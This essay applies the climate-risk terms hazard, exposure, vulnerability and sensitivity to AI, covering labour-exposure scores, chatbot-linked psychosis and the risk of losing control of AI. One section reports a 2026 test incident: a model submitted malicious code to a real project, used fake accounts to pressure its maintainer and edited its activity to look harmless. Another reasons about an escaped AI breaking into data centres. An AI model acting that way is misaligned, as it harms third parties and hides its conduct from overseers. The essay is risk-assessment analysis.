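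The four "determinants" of risk in their scheme are hazard, exposure, vulnerability and *response*, meaning the measures already in place to counteract the harm, such as data-protection law. Response comes from a 2021 framework by Simpson and colleagues for climate risks with many interacting causes. Each determinant has several "drivers", which can interact in three ways. They aggregate when they arise separately but add to the same risk, as biased data and coding mistakes might. They compound when their combination has an effect of its own, as when ethnicity, poverty and ill health together keep a person from getting help. They cascade when one sets off another, as when nobody can predict or manage a model because nobody can see how it reaches its decisions.

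It is not always clear where a factor belongs in this scheme. The Dutch childcare benefits law, for example, lacked a hardship clause. Novelli and colleagues count existing safeguards as response, but they also list a lack of suitable oversight bodies and procedures among the drivers of vulnerability. An assessor could therefore treat the missing clause as a weak response, a vulnerability or both, and counting it as both would raise the score twice. Zanotti and colleagues also mention capacity as a possible fourth component, but note that researchers usually treat it as part of vulnerability. That is closer to the definition the IPCC has used since 2012 and avoids the double counting.

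### Whose vulnerability

A larger disagreement is about who or what is vulnerable. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk published by governments, companies and other organisations. They concluded that all 16 considered vulnerability, by which they meant the internal weaknesses of an AI system. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, restated the scheme with four determinants, with the example of a program that predicts reoffending. They first listed ethnicity, economic conditions and education as vulnerabilities, and then wrote of the vulnerability of "the system and its users".

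| Work | Who or what counts as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | People and property in the examples; the AI system when they classify research |
| Xia and colleagues | The AI system |
| Zanotti and colleagues | People and assets that a system could harm, especially children and older adults |
| Novelli and colleagues | People, according to income, education, gender, ethnicity, health and age, and places without proper oversight |
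| Ferrigno and colleagues | Both the AI system and its users |

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "vulnerability" in both senses. In their chemical plant example, the workers are vulnerable. But when they sort AI safety research by the risk factor it reduces, they say that robustness research, which helps AI systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability.

People in computer security have long used "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in a program, so this usage is legitimate. If criminals attack a hospital's computers, the two meanings are nearly the same, because flaws in the software are part of what makes the hospital easy to harm. The meanings differ when the AI system is the source of the harm. Under Xia and colleagues' definition, the vulnerability in the Dutch case would be the model's use of nationality, and the parents would only be exposed. The tax administration could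 have repaired the model and reported that vulnerability had fallen, even if the parents were still as short of money and as unable to appeal as before. Researchers who score workers or countries, or who ask experts which groups AI could harm, apply the word to people and institutions, as climate researchers do.

### When the hazard depends on vulnerability

An assessor can usually estimate how high a river will rise without knowing much about the houses beside it, but an attacker chooses a target partly by how easy it is to attack. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a *threat* as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, so this kind of hazard is already defined in terms of vulnerability.

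Suppose criminals using an AI model make a total of ten attacks a year on two hospitals, A and B. Each hospital's vulnerability is the chance that an attack on it succeeds, which is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. Each successful attack does one unit of harm. The criminals divide their attacks in proportion to vulnerability, so A receives eight and B two. Expected harm is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 at A and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 at B, or 6.8 in total. The table compares this with what happens after one hospital improves its security.

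| | Attacks on A | Attacks on B | Harm at A | Harm at B | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 8 | 2 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| A's vulnerability falls to 0.4, attacks divided as before | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| A's vulnerability falls to 0.4, criminals choose again | 6.67 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| B's vulnerability falls to 0.1 instead, criminals choose again | 8.89 | 1.11 | 7.11 | 0.11 | 7.22 |

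If the attacks were storms, halving A's vulnerability would halve the harm at A and make no difference to B. But the criminals choose their targets again, so B's share of the attacks rises from a fifth to a third. Total harm falls to about 3.3, slightly lower than it would with storms, because more of the attacks now go to the harder target. But B's expected harm rises from 0.4 to about 0.67, although nothing at B has changed. A risk score given to B beforehand would now be too low, even though its vulnerability score would still be correct.

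In the last row, B improves, although it is already the better defended hospital. Total harm rises to about 7.2 because the improvement sends more attacks to A. Anyone who wanted to protect both hospitals should start with A, but B's managers have good reason to spend the money on B if they think only of their own patients.

These results depend on there always being ten attacks. Some criminals might give up as their targets became harder to attack. If four of the ten attackers stopped because of A's improvement, B would again receive two attacks and be no worse off.

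Attackers also use what they learn from failed attempts to design the next one. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against treating repeated phishing attempts as independent events. A calculation that assumes independence will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, an AI model itself chose a real target during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

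According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as its developer, Anthropic, confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, which AISI (2026) investigated further, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

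Hazard, exposure and vulnerability are hard to separate here. The project was exposed because strangers could propose changes to it, as they can to most public software projects, though nobody would have thought to list its maintainers as exposed to a government laboratory's test. Its vulnerability depended largely on how carefully they checked new code. The fake accounts were an attempt to weaken that check, so the hazard acted directly on the vulnerability. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Floods also weaken defences, but in ways an engineer can largely work out in advance.

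The figure of 10 in 122 does not establish a general rate. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The model may also have believed its targets were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Whether the model believed its targets were real matters a great deal for judging its alignment, but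 less to a maintainer, who has to deal with the same malicious code either way.

### Estimating a hazard without a long record

An engineer can estimate the height that a river exceeds about once in 50 years from a century of gauge readings, which include the years without floods. AI has no comparable record. Xia and colleagues mention a public database that had collected more than 2,200 reported AI incidents by January 2023, but estimating a frequency also requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

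Touzet and colleagues suggest two ways to manage without such data. Assessors can ask experts for probabilities in a structured way, and they can run thousands of simulations based on those estimates to see how much uncertainty the estimates imply. The simulations add no new observations. Touzet and colleagues also criticise the common practice of measuring only what a model can do. They regard capability as a stand-in for the hazard, one that leaves out who would use the model, against whom, and how the harm would come about.

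Even a good estimate may soon be out of date. AISI reported in 2026 that, in one narrow set of cyber tests, the length of tasks leading models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. At one doubling every four months, the length would grow eightfold in a year. Harm need not grow at the same rate, but an assessment that took a year to finish would understate the hazard its readers faced.

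A single model can also create many hazards. Zanotti and colleagues call large language models "multi-hazard systems" because the same model can misdiagnose a patient, make a costly mistake about the stock market or help somebody write malware. Sharma and Ravindranath advised climate assessors to choose indicators for a particular hazard. Assessors of a general-purpose model would therefore need a separate list of indicators for each use, since a clerk whose employer brings in the model may need savings and new skills, while a hospital under cyberattack needs backups. They could not draw up a list for uses that nobody has thought of.

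Zanotti and colleagues propose restricting such models in sensitive areas, such as medical diagnosis, and limiting the number of users at first while watching what happens. They concede that some risks appear only when many people use a system, so a small trial would miss them, while a larger trial is itself more dangerous. The AISI incident suggests another weakness. Limiting the number of users does little to limit exposure if the system can act online. The AISI test was a small trial inside one organisation, but its agents could reach people anywhere on the internet.

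### Hazards that people can withdraw

People can also switch off an AI system, which they cannot do with a storm. AISI stopped all of its evaluation runs within an hour of the security alert. Zanotti and colleagues make the same point by contrasting volcanoes, which nobody can stop from erupting, with asbestos, which several countries banned. Sharma and Ravindranath argue for starting with present weaknesses because no one can control a cloudburst. That argument is much weaker for AI, at least for a developer or a regulator, who may find it cheaper to change one model than to protect every possible target. It still largely holds for a hospital's managers, who cannot control a new model.

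Withdrawing a model may also delay the hazard only briefly. AISI compared leading closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In its cyber tests, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once people have downloaded a model, no one can recall every copy.

Climate researchers could fairly reply that people also help create climate hazards, as Malm argued about global warming. Zanotti and colleagues themselves advise against rigidly dividing natural from technological risks. Climate and AI hazards differ partly in how quickly people can change them. Lower emissions would change the weather over decades, whereas a company can withdraw a model from its own service in an afternoon.

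Protection in one place can also cause harm in another when the hazard is not intelligent. A levee on one bank can push floodwater onto the other, much as hospital A's better security sent attacks to hospital B. Climate researchers use the term *maladaptation* for a response to climate change that increases somebody's risk or vulnerability. The levee's effect is easier to predict, though, because water follows the shape of the land and does not adapt to defences as an attacker can.

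Novelli and colleagues adopted Simpson and colleagues' framework, including the idea that a response can raise risk as well as lower it. They argue that a regulator who bans an AI system also has to weigh the benefits people lose and the dangers of whatever replaces it. Banning a program that diagnoses skin cancer would prevent its misdiagnoses, but in a district without a dermatologist it might also leave some tumours undiscovered.

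Only two of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues reviewed covered risks that remain after a safeguard or arise from it, and both did so briefly. In one, users were simply asked whether there were any residual risks. They could answer fully by listing the dangers that a safeguard had failed to remove, without considering whether it had created new ones.

The July test did create a hazard. AISI ran it to find dangerous capabilities before they reached the public, but the internet access that made it more realistic also put strangers at risk. Anthropic notes that such access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI plans tighter controls that keep as much realism as possible, but it will probably have to give some up. A test in a closed network reveals less about what a model would do with the open connection a criminal could give it.

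## Exposure: who is in contact with AI, and what follows when everyone is

Flood assessors draw the likely edge of the water on a street plan and count whoever lives or works inside it as exposed. The line misses a few people, such as the schoolteacher on the hill, but it is a good place to start. No one can draw such a line for AI, because people come into contact with it in several unrelated ways. The software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 tried to pressure, for example, would not have been on anyone's list of exposed people.

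A clerk is exposed through work if AI could do some of the job. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is exposed through use. Hospital patients are exposed through dependence on a service. If criminals use a model to help them break into the hospital's computers, surgery may stop even for patients who have never used AI. The Dutch parents were exposed through decisions that officials made about them with the help of a scoring model. They could avoid the model only by giving up the benefit.

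The same person can be exposed in all four ways, and an assessor needs different records for each. Researchers have measured exposure through work in the most detail, probably because the records already existed. The US Department of Labor sponsors a database, O\*NET, that breaks about a thousand occupations into tasks. But to count the people whom public offices judge with the help of AI, an assessor would first have to find the AI systems those offices use.

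### How researchers score an occupation

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) created the exposure scores that many later studies build on. They took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET and asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each task took without lowering its quality. A task counts as directly exposed if the model could do this alone. Tasks that would need extra software built around the model, such as a tool that searches a company's files, get a separate label. The rest are unexposed.

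If D is the share of an occupation's tasks that are directly exposed, and S is the share that would need the extra software, the three measures are:

α = D

β = D + 0.5 × S

ζ = D + S

Most researchers use β. Eloundou and colleagues chose its half weight to allow for the investment that the extra software requires, but they did not estimate the weight from data.

A hypothetical office clerk has four equally important tasks. A model can draft letters on its own. It needs extra software to search the firm's old contracts, and in 2023 it also needed software to look up this week's supplier prices. It cannot greet visitors. The clerk's α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and ζ is 0.75.

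Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the measure. By the human raters' labels, about 3% of US workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed when only direct exposure counted. The share was 19% when tasks exposed only with extra software got half weight, and up to 49% when they got full weight.

An early version of GPT-4 also labelled the tasks. On the half-weight measure, its labels matched those of the human raters only about two-thirds of the time, though agreement was closer once Eloundou and colleagues averaged the scores by occupation. Most of the human raters did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. The method also takes little account of how important a task is, which produced some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

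An occupational exposure score describes the work itself, whereas exposure in the IPCC's present sense depends on where people are. Two bookkeepers get the same score even if one employer has brought in AI and the other has banned it. The scores are closer to a map of low-lying ground than to a flood map. They also don't show whether contact with AI does any harm. Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, so a worker with a high score could end up with a better job, lose the job or see no change.

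### How quickly the scores date

Raters using the rubric had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it, a reasonable assumption in early 2023. Summarising a longer document or looking something up online therefore counted as needing extra software, but by 2026 ordinary chatbots did both. If the invented clerk's chatbot can now find supplier prices unaided, β rises from 0.5 to 0.625 even though the job has not changed.

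*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives a better idea of the pace. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and scores each agent by the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

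A map of freelance work made in autumn 2025 would have marked about one project in forty as exposed to AI. By the following November, the right figure was about two in five. An exposure map is supposed to show where AI could reach, and for this kind of work a year-old map was too low by a factor of more than sixteen. Flood maps also go out of date as the climate warms, but much more slowly. The index behind these figures does not measure whether clients stopped hiring people, and freelance projects are only a small part of the economy.

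Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rescored the O\*NET tasks in *Who Counts as Exposed?* and found that better AI did not mean more exposed workers everywhere. Seven AI models labelled the tasks under a new rubric, which described a 2026 system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. The models also received recent news and research about each task and some facts about the workplace, and had to identify the step that took up most of the task's time.

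In the version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to fit actual use of Claude, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and for market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. These scores fell because the labelling changed, not because AI got worse at those jobs in three years. The new labels were stricter about work done in person or in real time, and much stricter about tasks that depended on software that did not yet exist. GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in the class that needed extra software or image tools, while the new models put only 12% to 24% there.

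Mouchel and colleagues then changed the half weight to see how much the results depended on it. The table gives the number of US workers (in millions) in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need more than the model alone | GPT-4's 2023 labels | 2026 labels | 2026 labels, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

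On the 2023 labels, the number of highly exposed workers can be 5.5 million or 74.1 million, depending on how much credit tasks get if they need extra software. The right amount cannot be determined from data. The adjusted 2026 index counts more exposed workers than the 2023 labels if these tasks get no credit, and fewer if they get half or full credit. A government that funds retraining for "highly exposed" occupations has therefore chosen an amount, perhaps without knowing it.

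### Counting actual use

Other researchers look at what people already do with AI. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. This half weight is unrelated to the one in β.

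Observed exposure is much lower than theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had an observed exposure of zero. Some tasks that look easy for AI had not appeared in the usage data. For example, authorising a repeat prescription counts as directly exposed on the 2023 labels, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

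Observed use is in one way firmer evidence, but the people who use a particular chatbot are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but produced 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% of those on the business version. Food preparation workers are 8.8% of employment and produced 0.7% of conversations.

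To find out how much this matters, Yin and Ogut built ten versions of an observed-use score that differed only in the source of the usage data. They estimated how each version related to employment, using a US survey with 13.1 million yearly observations of individuals from 2015 to 2024. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. When they replaced data from Claude's consumer users with data from its business customers, the effect changed sign. When they reweighted the Claude data to match each occupation's share of the workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

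Usage data can also miss displacement. A translator whose client has switched to AI stops translating, and so disappears from the records of translators who use AI. Yin and Ogut conclude that these records capture help for current users better than they capture replacement. They also calculate that if a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund followed the usage-based ranking, 39% of the money would go to occupations that the workforce-weighted ranking does not class as exposed.

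Observed exposure leaves out all the other ways people are exposed to AI. It would not count a Dutch parent whom an algorithm had flagged as a possible fraudster, because the parent never used the system.

### What exposure has predicted

Exposure scores predict fairly well which occupations take up AI. The 2023 scores correlate with actual adoption at about 0.67, according to an estimate that Manning and Aguirre cite in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026). They add that exposure may often be, at best, necessary for displacement but not sufficient, and that workers also differ in their ability to adjust.

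Exposed workers may keep their jobs when their exposure is concentrated in some tasks rather than spread across all of them. Suppose two jobs each have ten equal tasks, and AI can do half the work in both, so the average exposure of each is 0.5. In the first job, AI can do half of every task, so the employer can manage with fewer people. In the second, it can do five tasks completely and none of the other five, so workers can spend their time on the remaining tasks and may become more valuable.

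Hampole and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by comparing what AI developers wrote on their CVs with O\*NET task descriptions. In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, Papanikolaou (2025), who took part in that study, reports that higher average exposure reduced employment in an occupation, but that concentration of the exposure in a few tasks offset the loss. Highly paid occupations were the most exposed, yet demand for them rose modestly compared with others. Papanikolaou contrasts telephone operators, who lost their whole job to automatic switching, with economists who get a tool that files their expenses.

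Even growing demand for an occupation may not protect the people already in it. Papanikolaou also cites earlier work on US earnings from 1980 to 2010, which found that technologies that increased demand for an occupation slightly lowered the earnings of existing workers and raised those of newcomers. An occupation's score would not show this difference, since it is the same for both groups.

With AI, the worry has mostly been about newcomers to the workforce. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released August 2025) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month and sorts occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure scores. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed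 group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 0.89/1.10).

The first version of the study reported a gap of 13%, using a regression that adjusted for shocks to particular firms. On the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points rather than six. It exists mostly because employers are hiring fewer young people, not because more are leaving, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, with no sign of general job loss.

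Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education levels of occupations, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic found something similar with their own measure. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant difference. They found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers overall, and their method should have detected a rise of about one percentage point relative to other workers.

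A historical comparison casts more doubt on AI as the cause. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data to measure how much young workers' employment in exposed industries had declined relative to older workers and other industries. By the end of 2025 the relative decline was about 16%. They then applied the same exposure scores to two periods before large language models existed, and found relative declines of about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the recession of 2008 and 2009.

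The industries that score high on AI exposure also seem to be ones where young people do badly in a downturn. In the earlier recessions, employment in these industries fell for both younger and older workers, whereas in the recent episode the estimate for older workers is slightly positive, though imprecise. This fits the idea that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced staff, but does not establish it. Meng and Chen also found a relative decline of about 12% in a national survey that runs to September 2026, but a different way of averaging reduced it to about 2%.

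The strongest evidence of little effect comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large surveys of AI use to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours, for both workers and workplaces. Employers had reorganised tasks, and some people who used AI had moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings. An earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported average time savings of only 3%, which would make a large effect on jobs surprising. These results cover the period up to late 2024, and the Remote Labor Index suggests how much AI has improved since.

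Several US studies have found no clear effect either, but they could not have detected the largest effect anyone should have expected, in which employers turn all the time saved by AI into job cuts. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) note that US workers spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. They re-estimated two survey comparisons and found that neither would have revealed job cuts equal to all of that saved time. In one, workers saved 0.36 hours per hour of AI use, and the data were compatible with a loss of up to 0.39 hours of work per hour of AI use.

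Other studies disagree too. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites declines among young workers in Sweden and the United States, but also research in which the effect weakens after adjusting for remote work, and research that finds no distinct fall in junior hiring. For now, exposure scores predict reasonably well where employers will use AI, but are poor at predicting who will lose a job. They are most credible as a warning about young people looking for a first job in an exposed occupation, though even that pattern might partly reflect an ordinary downturn.

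### If everyone is exposed

Almost all of these studies compare exposed workers with less exposed ones. A global loss of control of AI would leave no less exposed group. This suggests a simple argument against using vulnerability assessment for the worst risks:

1. Mapping vulnerability helps only where some people are more vulnerable than others.
2. In a global loss of control everyone is exposed and nobody can cope, so nobody is more vulnerable than anyone else.
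3. Mapping vulnerability is therefore useless against a global loss of control.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and it matches the risk equation. If exposure and vulnerability are both 1 for every person on Earth, each person's risk equals the hazard, and it can be reduced only by working on the AI system.

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) made the fullest case for looking beyond the hazard. They argued that researchers on existential risk had concentrated on single spectacular events, such as an asteroid strike or the arrival of a superintelligent machine, and neglected the weaknesses that would let a lesser shock bring down a civilisation. They wrote that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die," and they treated exposure as the point where the two meet.

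The first premise is right about rankings. If every country has the same score, a fund cannot use the scores to divide its money. But an assessment can also look for weaknesses that everyone shares. Liu and colleagues give the examples of security flaws in computer chips used worldwide and the dependence of so many people on a few staple crops. If every country relied on the same faulty chip, they would all rank equally on that weakness, but governments would still want to know about it. A shared weakness is worth assessing if somebody could reduce it, even if no one has less of it today.

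A defender of the argument can reply that nobody could reduce this weakness, because no preparation would help against a system far more capable than we are. Liu and colleagues accept something similar for a small number of enormous hazards, where vulnerability and exposure may be irrelevant and the only option is to deal with the hazard directly. They do not list AI among these hazards. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

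It is hard to tell where the paper places AI. It describes AI as one of the technologies that create existential hazards, lists "misaligned" AI among the vulnerabilities that people maintain on purpose, and lists AI again, next to nuclear power, in its table of exposures. If the same thing can be a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure, a government cannot use the scheme to decide which of the three to work on. The paper also offers only categories and examples, with no estimate of how much any safeguard would lower the chance of catastrophe.

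Its examples are still useful because they describe routes to catastrophe that do not require superintelligence. AI-assisted surveillance might locate nuclear weapons that a country had thought were safely hidden, making nuclear war more likely. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might together damage trust so badly that governments could no longer cooperate on other dangers. *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report by Stauffer and colleagues for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, later took a similar approach, looking for hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe when they combine with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

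These routes suggest that the second premise describes only the end of a catastrophe, when everyone is affected and nobody can recover. Before that point, an uncontrollable AI system would probably have to get something from particular institutions, such as computing power from a data centre, money from a bank or materials from a laboratory. Some institutions are much better defended than others. In the July incident, one software project's maintainer refused the malicious code, which another project might have accepted.

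Suppose a system that has escaped control needs a large amount of computing power, and can get it by breaking into any one of three data centres. Its chances of success are 0.9 at the first, 0.5 at the second and 0.2 at the third. If it has one attempt and picks the easiest target, better security at the third centre would make no difference. If the first centre were as secure as the third, the system's best chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Everyone in the world is equally exposed to what happens after a successful break-in, and nobody could cope with it, but a regulator can still work out where to spend money by comparing the three centres.

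The example depends on the system having few targets and few attempts. If it can try all three centres, and each attempt is independent, it gets into at least one with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.96 before the improvement and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.68 after it. With twenty centres to try, all as secure as the third, the probability is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99. Finding the weakest institution is then of little use, because the system would very probably get into at least one even if all were as secure as the strongest. The same is true if the system is so capable that it would almost certainly get into any centre it tried.

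So the argument holds for a very capable system with many ways to get what it needs, but fails for a weaker one that must go through a few institutions. Nobody knows in advance which kind it would be. The difference matters because the institutions can be protected only before control is lost, and protecting them also helps against ordinary criminals. But the assessment would have to cover institutions rather than people, so a table of exposed occupations would be no use.

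A ranking of badly defended data centres or laboratories would also be hard to publish. Unlike a flood map, which does not make the flood worse, it could help a human or AI attacker choose a target. Assessors would probably have to give each institution its result in private, and a regulator would need the whole list.

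## Sensitivity: why the same contact harms some people more

In a heatwave, a 25-year-old roadworker who lays asphalt all afternoon has far more contact with the heat than an 80-year-old woman who sits indoors. But an hour at the same temperature is more dangerous for her. Older people sweat less and their hearts send less blood to the skin, and some common medicines also make it harder for the body to cool down. The heatwave of August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France, most of them aged 75 or over.

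The widow is less exposed to heat than the roadworker but more sensitive to it. Sensitivity depends on both the person and the hazard. An assessor can learn a lot from the widow's age about how heat would affect her, but nothing about how hail would affect her roof.

Sensitivity differs from coping capacity. If a neighbour with a cool flat takes in a widow during a heatwave, the widow's body tolerates heat no better, but she is more likely to survive. Assessors often know only people's ages, and age is related to exposure, sensitivity and coping capacity, since older people tend to spend less time outdoors, tolerate heat less well and live alone. A planner therefore can't tell from a map of residents over 75 whether to send doctors or visitors.

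### The same distinctions for a chatbot

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Most people probably find this pleasant or mildly annoying, but it could do much more harm to somebody who has started to believe that the neighbours are spying on them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions develop when a user's existing weaknesses and habits of use interact with traits of the chatbot, such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They call the mechanism provisional.

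If they are right, a person is sensitive to a particular chatbot rather than to AI in general. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that clinicians judged an updated GPT-5 to give 39% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o in difficult mental-health conversations. A user who switched from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5 would be in less danger even though nothing about the user had changed.

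Exposure is easier to measure than sensitivity, and people can easily mistake it for sensitivity. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that less than 2% of them used it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If, to simplify, 2% of teenagers used a chatbot for three hours every day and the rest for 15 minutes, the heavy users would account for about 20% of the total time (3.6 of 18.3 minutes a day per teenager). If harm rose in proportion to time and they suffered 20% of it, they would have had more contact than other teenagers but would be no more sensitive.

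### Estimates from the developers

OpenAI's 2025 report also estimated the shares of users who showed signs of crisis. The last column of the table applies those shares to a billion weekly users, which ChatGPT had passed by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The shares may have changed since the 2025 report.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, per billion users |
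|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false alarms, which matter a great deal when the signs are rare. Suppose that 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It flags 630 people correctly and 999 incorrectly, so the estimate is 0.16%, more than twice the true share of 0.07%.

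The figures estimate how many possibly sensitive people are in contact with ChatGPT. Even a perfect count would not measure their sensitivity, because people bring their crises to ChatGPT as they do to friends and doctors, and, as OpenAI points out, some distress will appear in any user base this large. To find out whether these people are more sensitive, a researcher would have to compare how they and other users fare after similar replies.

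*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, comes closest to that comparison. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. The models checked whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example because the AI confirmed that a conspiracy was persecuting the user. They also rated the user's vulnerability, based on circumstances such as a mental-health crisis, isolation or a major upheaval rather than membership of a group. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

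Sharma and colleagues then took the conversations with at least a moderate potential for distortion and checked how many contained signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that the AI had written. The share rose with the user's vulnerability. This comparison holds contact roughly constant, as a measure of sensitivity should, but more vulnerable users may still have had worse conversations within that group. The same model rated both vulnerability and harm from the same transcript, so a user's distraught tone could have raised both ratings.

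Actual distortion was more strongly associated with users' emotional attachment to the AI and their willingness to treat it as an authority than with vulnerability. Users also rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average, so a company that waited for complaints would miss many of them.

### Who turns up in the records of harm

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three in a comparison group of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI for harmless things like finding recipes.

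Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of psychosis may make people particularly sensitive. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how much anyone used chatbots, and people in a first episode may use them more. Clinicians looking for the cause of a new illness may also be more likely to ask about ChatGPT and record the answer.

Earlier hospital stays, medication and suicide attempts did not distinguish the groups, but with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Of the patients whose psychosis had worsened, 57% had been in a psychiatric hospital before, compared with 82% of those whose use was harmless.

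The 28 cases were 0.013% of the patients. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two figures seem hard to compare. The first is the share of patients whose clinicians recorded a harmful effect at some point in more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of users with possible symptoms, from any cause, in one week.

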